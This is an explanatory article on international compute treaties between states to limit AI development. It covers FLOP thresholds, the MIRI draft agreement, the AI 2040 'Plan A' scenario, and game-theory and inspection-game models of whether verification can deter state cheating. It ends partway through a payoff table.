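# Compute treaties and cheating: can verification make agreements to limit AI development stable?

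## What is a compute treaty, and what race is it meant to stop?

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit or monitor the development of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power it uses. The term covers looser accords between governments as well as ratified treaties. The parties would count chips and monitor their use, because chips are easier to track than ideas. No compute treaty is in force, and the United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, have so far agreed to little more than talks about AI. Research groups have nonetheless drafted such agreements in some detail. The drafts share a well-known weakness, which is that each party gains if it cheats while the others comply. Most of the debate about them is over whether inspections can remove that gain.

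### Chips, FLOP and training runs

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems, and also the chips that supply it. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation on a chip. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The size of a training run is the total FLOP it uses, however long it takes, and most proposals limit this total.

A training run is any process that adjusts an AI model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine what the model does. The term covers both the first long run on a huge amount of data (pre-training) and later changes to the resulting model (post-training). Running a model to answer a user's question, which is called inference, doesn't change its parameters.

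Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set one H100-equivalent at 990 trillion FLOP per second in a 16-bit number format. Their paper contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and it includes a calculation that shows how the units fit together:

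total FLOP = chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

An H100 chip runs about twice as fast in an 8-bit format as in a 16-bit one, but real training might achieve only half of the peak speed. Training in 8-bit would therefore run at roughly the chip's 16-bit peak of 990 trillion FLOP per second. At that rate, 16 H100s would perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP a day, reaching 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. At the same rate per chip, a thousand chips would reach 10²⁴ in under twelve days, and a hundred thousand in under three hours.

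A compute threshold is a point on this scale, or on the scale of chip capacity, above which a treaty bans an activity or requires a party to declare it and accept monitoring.

### The race

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each competitor gives up safety for speed because its rivals may do so. Suppose two developers would each like to spend a year testing a powerful system before going further. If either suspects the other of skipping the tests, it expects to lose by waiting, so both end up skipping them. This can happen even if neither is reckless. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) explains that the point of a US–China deal is to let each country take its time over safety without fearing that the other is cutting corners to get ahead.

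One country cannot end the race by stopping. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, they think the pause would last until the next developer caught up, probably a couple of years later.

People disagree about what makes the AI race dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that building superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, with present methods could end in human extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave Lawfare a longer list of dangers in August 2026: loss of control over AI, then concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with bioweapons. Semafor reported that "accelerationists", who want AI to advance faster,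 dismiss the extinction argument. Governments could sign a compute treaty without agreeing on which fear is right, but each would have to think an unrestrained race worse for itself than mutual restraint, so a government that expects to win, and expects winning to be safe, has no reason to sign.

### Why compute is the handle

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organization's Scientific Advisory Board, puts necessity first among the technical arguments for compute: frontier AI cannot do without it. (That holds less firmly each year, since better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability.)

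Compute is also bulky, so the largest AI supercomputers are hard to hide, as are their power lines. In March 2025 the most powerful was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts its hardware cost at $7 billion and its power demand at about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. If the trend up to then continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would hold two million chips and draw 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

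AI chips also come from a narrow supply chain. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three plants can run the production process behind most AI chips. Those plants need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns and which only ASML, a Dutch company, builds. Two or three firms dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Inspectors in a few dozen buildings could in principle see nearly every new AI chip.

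But China is building its own chip supply chain, with Huawei designing the chips and SMIC making them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports to the country paused. A treaty that covered only Nvidia and TSMC would miss much of the computing power it was meant to limit. Inspectors would also need China to let them into SMIC's plants.

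Software can't be controlled this way, because anyone who holds a model's parameters can copy them, and many developers publish theirs. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using the ones already released. Ideas spread even more easily. For example, Google's researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's language models.

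### Four kinds of agreement

States could use control over compute for quite different ends, and the choice decides what inspectors have to find out.

The mildest version is a duty to give notice of large training runs. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account of the draft treaty from 2026, describes a staged path in which the United States and China first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. A duty to give notice doesn't prohibit any runs, so a party can violate it only by failing to announce a large one. To detect a violation, the other side needs to know that a run is taking place but not much about its contents.

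A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set a similar limit in arms control, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Inspectors verifying a cap have to measure the size of runs, and they also have to worry that a party will split one big run across many small sites.

A full halt, the most demanding kind of treaty for the parties, forbids all new training. It simplifies one part of inspection, because inspectors have to tell training from inference but no longer have to count operations.

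The last kind is a rule that development must meet safety conditions, so training continues but not with methods that the parties consider dangerous. Inspectors then need to see the methods themselves, and somebody has to decide which are safe, which is harder. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, a Chinese company comes close in 2031 to building an AI that can keep learning on the job. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until China agrees. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that this is only half an agreement, since states sign agreements to replace that kind of contest with a procedure. Kokotajlo replied that even a loosely structured deal would improve on the status quo, and that he would welcome a better procedure if someone had one. The objection seems right as far as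 it goes, because compliance with a safety condition depends on who judges what is safe, while compliance with a cap does not require anyone's opinion.

### The MIRI draft

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published its draft agreement in November 2025. It combines a very low compute cap with a notice requirement below the cap, and would in effect halt AI development at the frontier. The United States and China would sit on an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work.

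| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| up to 10²² FLOP | no report and no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report with code, data and estimated FLOP; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; listed techniques only |
| above 10²³ FLOP, if it modifies an existing model | banned |
| above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |

The ban starts well below the amount of compute developers already use to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI's summary cites an estimate that some 30 models had passed 10²⁵ by 2025. Scher and colleagues defend the low threshold because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will yield a more capable model in future than it does now. The treaty separately limits modifications to existing models because it cannot recall those whose parameters have been published,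 but can stop anyone from improving them much. The technical body could also exempt particular uses, such as medical systems or self-driving cars.

Limits on total FLOP are of little use if nobody knows where the chips are, so the draft also sets a hardware threshold. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, counts as a "covered chip cluster". Within 120 days, each party must find all of its covered clusters and bring them into declared facilities. It must also hand over a register with locations and, where possible, serial numbers, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before it moves chips. Owners keep their property, and large data centers can stay where they are, but a small cluster may have to move into a bigger hall, where its owner uses it remotely. The threshold is 16 because, by the calculation above, an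 illegal run would take two years on a cluster that an owner may keep outside the system. Scher and colleagues admit that a threshold this low will be challenging to enforce.

Under the treaty, inspectors follow new chips from fabrication to installation, and any plant they cannot monitor has to stop making AI chips.

The draft's most contentious part restricts research on more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and techniques for training one model across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but include them because a cap on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better algorithms. They think the halt could last for decades. They concede that the political will for it does not exist and that further advances in AI could make the design less effective.

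### Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a year-by-year story. In the story, the AI race would produce superintelligence in 2030 if left alone. Instead, in 2029, after an election dominated by AI, the American president chooses a deal with China, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview from the same month, gives the authors' estimate of a 5 to 20 percent chance that anything like this will happen.

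Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, describes how the plan would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. They track down existing chips through power use and sales records, and the AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent. Both old and new chips go to licensed data centers, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors can check on the other country. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo expects the first round of hardware to cost single-digit billions of dollars.

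Plan A contains two pauses. *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) describes the first, at the start, when both countries declare their compute and stop all new training runs while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "total research transparency", which requires companies to publish their algorithms and training methods, but not the parameters of their best models, because a secret project could use them. Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) adds that a consortium of governments decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use. A ceiling on capabilities rises for both countries together. The second pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts. Developers then put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intended, and the pause can last until that problem is solved.

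MIRI proposes simply staying halted. The scenario treats this as a serious option, which it calls Plan S, but argues that it probably wouldn't last. The START treaties on nuclear arms broke down after about thirty years, and a longer halt gives a secret project more time. The scenario says that someone should prefer the halt if they expect the deal to be stable and see little safety benefit in training better models early on. The choice between the two designs therefore depends partly on how long verification can keep working.

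### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what a party does, and verification means judging from that and other evidence whether the party complies. Electricity meters and server hall cameras at a data center are monitoring tools. Verification is using the readings to conclude, for example, that the hall ran only inference that month and did no training. Even a meter that works perfectly may not provide enough evidence to settle that question. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be turned off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This works only for declared compute, which is the chips and data centers that a party has reported. Inspectors are not present at hidden compute, which the party should have reported but did not, so they cannot confirm that it is off.

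Alexander says Plan A aims for a "trustless" deal that is impossible to cheat, yet by the plan's own estimate 1.5 percent of chips would stay hidden. Suppose a country owns a million H100-equivalents and hides that share. Those 15,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. Verification would have failed to enforce the cap, but it is less clear that the country would have gained anything. Scher and colleagues chose the limit because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, so a single run just past it might not be catastrophic. The AI Futures Project calculates that a project on the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But Scher and colleagues also insist that a breakout to superintelligence, in which one party succeeds before others can respond, must not happen even once. Must verification then be free of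 loopholes, or only good enough that cheating isn't worthwhile?

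## Why would a state cheat on an agreement it prefers to a race?

How good inspections have to be depends on how much the parties want to cheat. A state that prefers an agreement to a race may still want to cheat, because it may like cheating while its rival complies better than either a race or both of them keeping the agreement.

### Two games

Suppose states A and B have signed a compute treaty and each secretly chooses whether to comply. Either both comply, both cheat (which returns them to the race), only A cheats, or only B cheats. A's best choice depends on how it ranks these four outcomes.

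In a prisoner's dilemma, a state's best outcome is cheating alone, followed by mutual compliance, the race, and complying alone. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher, illustrates this with a simplified nuclear build-up. Weapons cost 1 to build, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its rival, but if both build, neither can take anything. The ranking in a stag hunt is the same except that mutual compliance comes first and cheating alone second. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The right-hand column shows their illustrative numbers.

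| Outcome | A's payoff in the nuclear build-up (prisoner's dilemma) | A's payoff in the race to superintelligence (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| only A cheats | 1 | 2 |
| both comply | 0 | 10 |
| both cheat | −1 | 1 |
| only B cheats | −2 | 0 |

In the nuclear build-up, A does better by cheating whatever B does. If B complies, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by complying. If B cheats, A gets −1 by cheating and −2 by complying. The same is true for B, so both cheat and get −1, although both would rather have the 0 they would get by complying. The race is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices that neither side can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Trust doesn't help, because A would still gain by cheating even if it were certain that B would comply. The agreement can last only if something changes the payoffs, such as a good chance that inspectors will catch a cheater and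 that a penalty will follow.

In the stag hunt, A wants to comply if it expects B to comply (a payoff of 10 rather than 2) and to cheat if it expects B to cheat (1 rather than 0). Mutual compliance and the race are both equilibria, and which one the states reach depends on how confident each is that the other will comply. If A thinks B will comply with probability p, complying is worth 10p to A and cheating is worth 2p + (1 − p). A therefore complies if p is above 1/9 (about 11 percent). Katzke and Futerman conclude that even quite poor verification could support an agreement.

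That conclusion depends on how bad it is to comply alone. If A valued that outcome at −20 instead of 0, because a rival with a secret superintelligence could do as it liked, A would need to be 72 percent confident that its rival would comply, a much higher threshold than before. The game would still be a stag hunt, because A would still prefer to comply if its rival did.

### What a race does to safety

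Both games assume that a race is bad. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how bad it would be if teams could trade safety for speed. Each team in the model has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

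Take n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one of them shaves a small amount ε off its safety level, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The price is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Each team keeps shaving until the gain no longer exceeds the price, at

s = μ / (e × n)

or stays at complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More rivals and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because when capabilities differ widely a team gains little by cutting corners.

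Armstrong and colleagues then let teams learn more. The chance of disaster below comes from setting e = 1 and μ = 2 in their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it takes few when the second-place team is close. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

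This is awkward for a treaty that sends inspectors into each side's data centers. If the inspectors found that the two countries were equally advanced and the treaty then collapsed, both would know that cutting corners could decide the race.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that the warning holds only in some races. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, with a parameter m for how decisive a lead is. When m is 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows even a tiny lead becomes a sure win. Learning a rival's capability leads states to compete less if they are far apart, but to cut back on safety if they are close. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the harmful effect outweighs the helpful one only when m is above about 6, and in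 less decisive races openness makes everyone safer.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States built fast in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had over a thousand. They use the launch of Sputnik to illustrate the opposite danger, in which a public success by a close rival set off a race. These examples show that both effects are possible, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the cells of their table, so the cases don't test the theory.

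The atomic bomb project suggests that decisiveness changes over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942, the American and British governments knew roughly what building a bomb would take, and the research had become secret. The United States later tested a bomb even though Edward Teller, one of its physicists, had feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If AI follows this pattern, a treaty would be hardest to maintain once everyone could see how to build superintelligence.

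### When it pays to keep the agreement

Teams in these models can choose how careful to be, but they have no treaty to keep or break. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model that choice. Their report is about tamper-resistant processors that would enforce rules on AI chips, but the calculation applies to other compute treaties too. Two blocs already have an agreement, and one of them considers cheating in secret. Once the other finds out, it drops the agreement as well and an open race begins. Aarne and Petrie set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and use three more quantities:

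- U(W) is the value of winning the race safely, compared with cooperation.
- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which they value at 0.
- P(W|D) is the chance that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, that is, to cheat.

Losing the race is also worth 0. A cheater collects U(W) only if there is no catastrophe and it wins, so cooperation holds when

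U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the first two terms multiply to 1.35, so cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74 percent chance of winning. If U(W) is 2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent. A modest increase in how much a state values winning therefore brings the threshold close to 50 percent, the chance each of two equal rivals starts with.

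Above some level of risk, cheating never benefits a state, even one that is sure to win. When P(W|D) is 1, the condition for this is U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, or P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W). Aarne and Petrie's appendix mistakenly gives the threshold as 1/U(W). The two expressions agree only at U(W) = 2, where both equal 50 percent. At U(W) = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent and the printed one is 67 percent. For more ambitious states, those with U(W) above 2, the error makes agreements look safer than they are. If U(W) is 4 and the risk is 30 percent, the printed rule implies that no state would gain by cheating, but any state with more than a 36 percent chance of winning would.

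The same formula shows when a state doesn't prefer the agreement in the first place. Without a head start, each side expects to win an open race half the time, so the race is worth half of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)). At a 10 percent risk this exceeds 1 once U(W) passes about 2.2, and such a state would rather race openly than cooperate. Below about 1.1 it would not cheat even if victory were certain. In between, the decision depends on P(W|D), and this is the quantity that inspectors can change: the sooner they find a violation, the smaller the cheater's head start. (How likely detection must be is a further calculation.)

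Aarne and Petrie estimate that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that values territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and close to 1 for a state that mainly wants to keep what it has. They use 1.5 as a compromise. Their estimate of P(doom) starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise that figure because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than the average future. Both estimates are reasonable guesses, but whether a state cheats depends on what its leaders believe, and a survey of researchers is weak evidence of that.

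Aarne and Petrie also concede that treating defeat as no better than catastrophe is unrealistic, since most states would rather lose to other humans than to an AI. Correcting this assumption makes cheating more attractive, because losing is less bad. If defeat is worth 0.5 in their main example, the chance of winning needed to make cheating worthwhile falls from 74 to 61 percent. A cheater with a large lead could also slow down and use some of it to work on safety, which would reduce its own P(doom).

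### Which game is the AI race?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a well-known 2024 argument for the pessimistic view by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that governments that take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean falling behind for good. The governments that want a treaty out of fear would therefore also be tempted to break it. The essay also quotes Hunter Ash, who contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country under nuclear attack can retaliate, and knowing this deters both sides from attacking. But a country that has kept its promise not to build superintelligence has no way to retaliate against a rival that builds it, and by then it is too late to start a project of its own. Ash thinks deterrence fails unless P(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe, is well above 50 percent.

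Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reached a milder version of this conclusion with a formal model. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between a normal program and a faster one that neglects safety. They are more likely to accelerate when the benefits of coming first exceed the perceived risks of rushing. When the perceived risks exceed the benefits, cooperation is more stable, but the countries may still accelerate. The model assumes that exactly one country will build artificial general intelligence, AI that can replace human thinking on most or all important tasks. It therefore fits a treaty about safety conditions better than a treaty to halt, under which nobody would build it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND,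 added accumulating existential risk to a series of such games and found that this could create conditions for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman start from the pessimists' premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. If so, a country that sees its rival getting close has reason to attack the project before it is finished, because afterwards even its nuclear deterrent might not protect it. If the project survives, its builders have to control a system that can defeat every army on Earth, including their own. They would have little time to work out how, because a decisive advantage requires progress too fast for others to catch up. And if they do control it, the few people in charge also hold a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, so a country that races to protect democracy might lose its own.

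A rational state may still race. For example, the United States might see a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If it considers those outcomes equally bad, building carries half the risk, so it builds. To change that decision, a treaty would have to lower the chance that China builds one to less than 10 percent.

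The dangers Katzke and Futerman list show that both states would be better off without a race, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. For the race to be a stag hunt, the dangers must also outweigh what a state would gain by cheating alone. Loss of control might outweigh that gain, since it threatens the cheater as much as anyone. Concentration of power is less of a deterrent to leaders, who would hold that power, than to the citizens who would lose it. The threat of attack deters only projects that the rival can see. Katzke and Futerman reply that a project would need huge data centers that satellites could spot, though they accept that better algorithms or training spread across many sites could change this. So their claim that the race is a stag hunt already relies on some ability to detect cheating.

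*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a formula for the boundary. If W is the value of victory and D is the loss from catastrophe, both measured relative to a world in which nobody builds, cheating on a compliant rival is no longer worthwhile when P(doom) exceeds W / (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the boundary is 10 percent. Ash's 50 percent is correct only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than victory is good. The formula does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the worse losing would be, the more confident a state must be that its rival will comply before it complies itself.

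A 2026 preprint contains both games and shows how a state could move from one to the other. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, include two authors affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. They assume that a winner who raced causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time, and they measure the cost of catastrophe against the benefit of a safe win. Take two equally capable states, a winner that takes everything, and little uncertainty about what it takes to succeed. In their formulas, racing is then the only equilibrium while catastrophe costs less than about 1.6 times what victory is worth. From 1.6 to 8.9 the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 each state prefers to pause whatever the other does. If the uncertainty doubles, the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing no longer brings such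 a reliable advantage. (A "pause" here means developing with maximum safety, and one side still wins in the end, so the result is less directly about a halt than the authors suggest.)

The leader and the laggard in a race have different incentives to cheat. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, it prefers to pause once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Not every laggard takes such risks in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races. One that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

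Both sides of this argument think superintelligence would be decisive. They disagree about how likely the winner is to lose control, how bad that would be compared with how good winning would be, and whether a secret project could get far enough to matter. Each government also has to guess how its rival answers these questions, because inspectors who count chips can't observe how much a government fears its own AI. An American president who is sure that racing would be suicidal still has to worry if Chinese leaders think the risk of losing control is 2 percent. Those leaders might then be in a prisoner's dilemma, and might cheat even if they trusted the United States completely to comply.

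### When there may be no second round

States deal with each other repeatedly, which usually helps cooperation. Suppose the nuclear build-up above repeats every year, and each side complies until the other cheats, then never complies again. If the agreement is worth 0 a year to each side, a cheater gets 1 in the first year and −1 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, cheating is worth 1 − δ/(1 − δ) in total, which is negative when δ is above one half. A moderately patient state therefore complies even in a prisoner's dilemma.

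This works only if the victim can still retaliate. Suppose instead that cheating has a probability w of ending the contest for good, and that a cheater who wins then gains 1 every year, while one who fails loses 1 as before. At δ = 0.9, cheating is worthwhile once w exceeds 44 percent. At δ = 0.99 the threshold is 49.5 percent, and no amount of patience raises it above 50 percent, because a state that cares more about the future also cares more about having won. Economists have found a similar effect in models of war. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) cites a result by Garfinkel and Skaperdas that two well-informed rivals may fight because an advantage won today also benefits the winner later. In Gan's own model of an AI pause, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when the terms are good enough to support cooperation.

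Repetition still helps deter violations too small to decide the race, such as a late report or a few missing chips. It also lets states trade restraint for other benefits. In *The IAEA Solution*, a dynamic model of technology races, a laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact sometimes enforces itself, because the laggard would lose each year's shared discoveries if it cheated.

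How well repetition deters cheating therefore depends on the speed of a breakout. If a secret project on hidden chips would need more than a decade, as the AI Futures Project calculates, the other side would have many chances to notice and respond. If better algorithms cut that to a few months, the two states would be back in a game they play only once.

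## How much detection is enough to deter cheating?

If a secret breakout takes a year, the other side has a year to notice it. How good its inspections must be depends on whether they are meant to catch every violation, catch serious violations early enough for a response, or only make cheating less attractive than complying. These standards can differ greatly. In a recent model of an AI pause, inspections just good enough to deter cheating would still miss about two in three attempts.

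### Certainty, timely detection and deterrence

Certainty means that no violation can escape detection. Plan A's aim of a deal that is impossible to cheat comes close to this standard, but people on both sides of the older arms control debate gave up on it long ago. The foreword to Allan Krass's book on verification, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says that nobody can have total certainty and that the question is what scale of evasion would matter militarily. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty*, which criticizes the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, also accepts that verification between sovereign nations is never perfect and considers whether it is good enough given the risks.

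Timely detection is a less demanding standard. During the debate over the INF Treaty, which banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* explained that "effective" verification meant the United States should be able to detect the other side exceeding the limits in any militarily significant way in time to respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) credits the definition to Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) uses nearly the same test. Small violations may go unnoticed under this standard.

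People disagree about which violations are too small to matter. US administrations in the 1970s asked only for "adequate" verification, which the SIPRI book connects to a belief that marginal changes between two huge arsenals don't matter. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how the Reagan administration adopted a stricter test, "effective" verification, which emphasized on-site inspection. SIPRI's book attributes this test to a doctrine that sees value in even a marginal superiority. The book, written after almost 40 years of arms control, concludes that a verification system can keep working only if the standard is to find militarily significant violations in time to respond.

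New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, so a few hidden ones would have changed little. Under a compute treaty, an unregistered cluster of 20 H100s might matter as little, but a secret superintelligence project could decide which side wins.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), by the game theorists Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty with a co-author, counts a violation as deterred if the inspected party expects to gain less from it than from behaving legally. Krieger and colleagues apply this idea to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, and call its safeguards effective if legal behavior is the state's equilibrium strategy. Two officials could therefore agree that a treaty's verification is "effective" while one means that inspectors would find a breakout in time and the other means that nobody would want to try one.

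Timely detection usually helps deter cheating, as the CIA statement pointed out. But if the only consequence of being caught is having to stop, a state loses nothing by trying to cheat, however quickly inspectors work. And a state that would lose a great deal if caught may comply even when inspectors would probably miss a violation.

### An inspector with one visit

Game theorists have studied this kind of deterrence since the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of events, such as earth tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. In the inspection games that followed, a state that can count the inspector's visits decides whether and when to cheat.

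The smallest interesting case has two months and one visit. The state can cheat in either month or in neither. The visit finds a violation only if both happen in the same month. The state's payoff is 1 if it cheats undetected, -1 if it is caught, and 0 if it complies.

If the inspector always comes in the first month, the state will cheat in the second, so the inspector has to choose at random. Let p be the probability that it comes in the first month. A state that cheats at once expects (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. A state that waits sees whether the inspector comes. With probability p it does, and the state can then cheat safely in the second month and gain 1. Otherwise the visit is still to come and the state complies, for a payoff of 0. Waiting is therefore worth p. The inspector can hold the state's gain lowest by making the two options equally good:

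1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3

The inspector should save its visit for the second month two times out of three, because the threat of a visit restrains the state only while the inspector can still make one.

Bernhard von Stengel's *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) solves the game for any number of periods and visits. With the same payoffs, the state's expected gain is 0.90 with one visit in twenty months and 0.18 with six visits in twelve months. He also shows that the inspector's best probability of visiting in each period doesn't depend on how many violations the state has already got away with, which is useful because inspectors seldom know what they have missed.

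In the two-month game the state expects to gain 1/3, so the visit does not deter it. A bigger penalty reduces the gain but can't remove it. If getting caught costs b instead of 1, the same calculation gives the state 1/(2 + b), which is always above zero because the state can wait for the visit and cheat afterwards. Krieger and colleagues also report no deterrent effect in their version with a fixed number of inspections. (The result is less bleak if a later visit can still find traces of an earlier violation, as *Timely inspection and deterrence* allows.)

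In 1966, Michael Maschler improved the inspector's position by letting it announce and commit to its probability of inspecting, without revealing the dates. The state then has no reason to cheat while inspections remain. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, note that this suits arms control, where an inspector can reasonably publish its strategy but a would-be violator can't. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, likewise describe this kind of public commitment, known as leadership, as a natural fit for inspection.

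A simpler remedy is not to cap the number of visits. Suppose the inspector visits each month with probability h, regardless of what happened before. If an undetected violation earns the state a prize of 1 and a detected one brings a penalty of b, a one-month violation is worth (1 − h) − bh, which is negative once h is above 1/(1 + b). If the penalty equals the prize, the inspector must visit at least half the time, but if it is nine times the prize, a 10 percent chance each month is enough.

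An inspectorate that monitors several states must also decide how to divide its effort among them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, a study motivated by the IAEA's work, looked for the least effort needed to deter both of two states. If each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of detection than the one before, the inspectorate should spread its effort over both. If each extra unit adds more, as when a brief visit finds almost nothing, it should pick one state at random and put all its effort there.

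### The least monitoring that deters

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modeled an AI pause as a similar game in a preprint dated November 2026. In the game, two countries have agreed to stop improving their AI, and each decides whether to comply or secretly continue.

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each of two countries and that strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one breaks out and the other does not respond. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90 percent if neither country advances, 80 percent if one does and 60 percent if both do. Developing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

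| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| it breaks out and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
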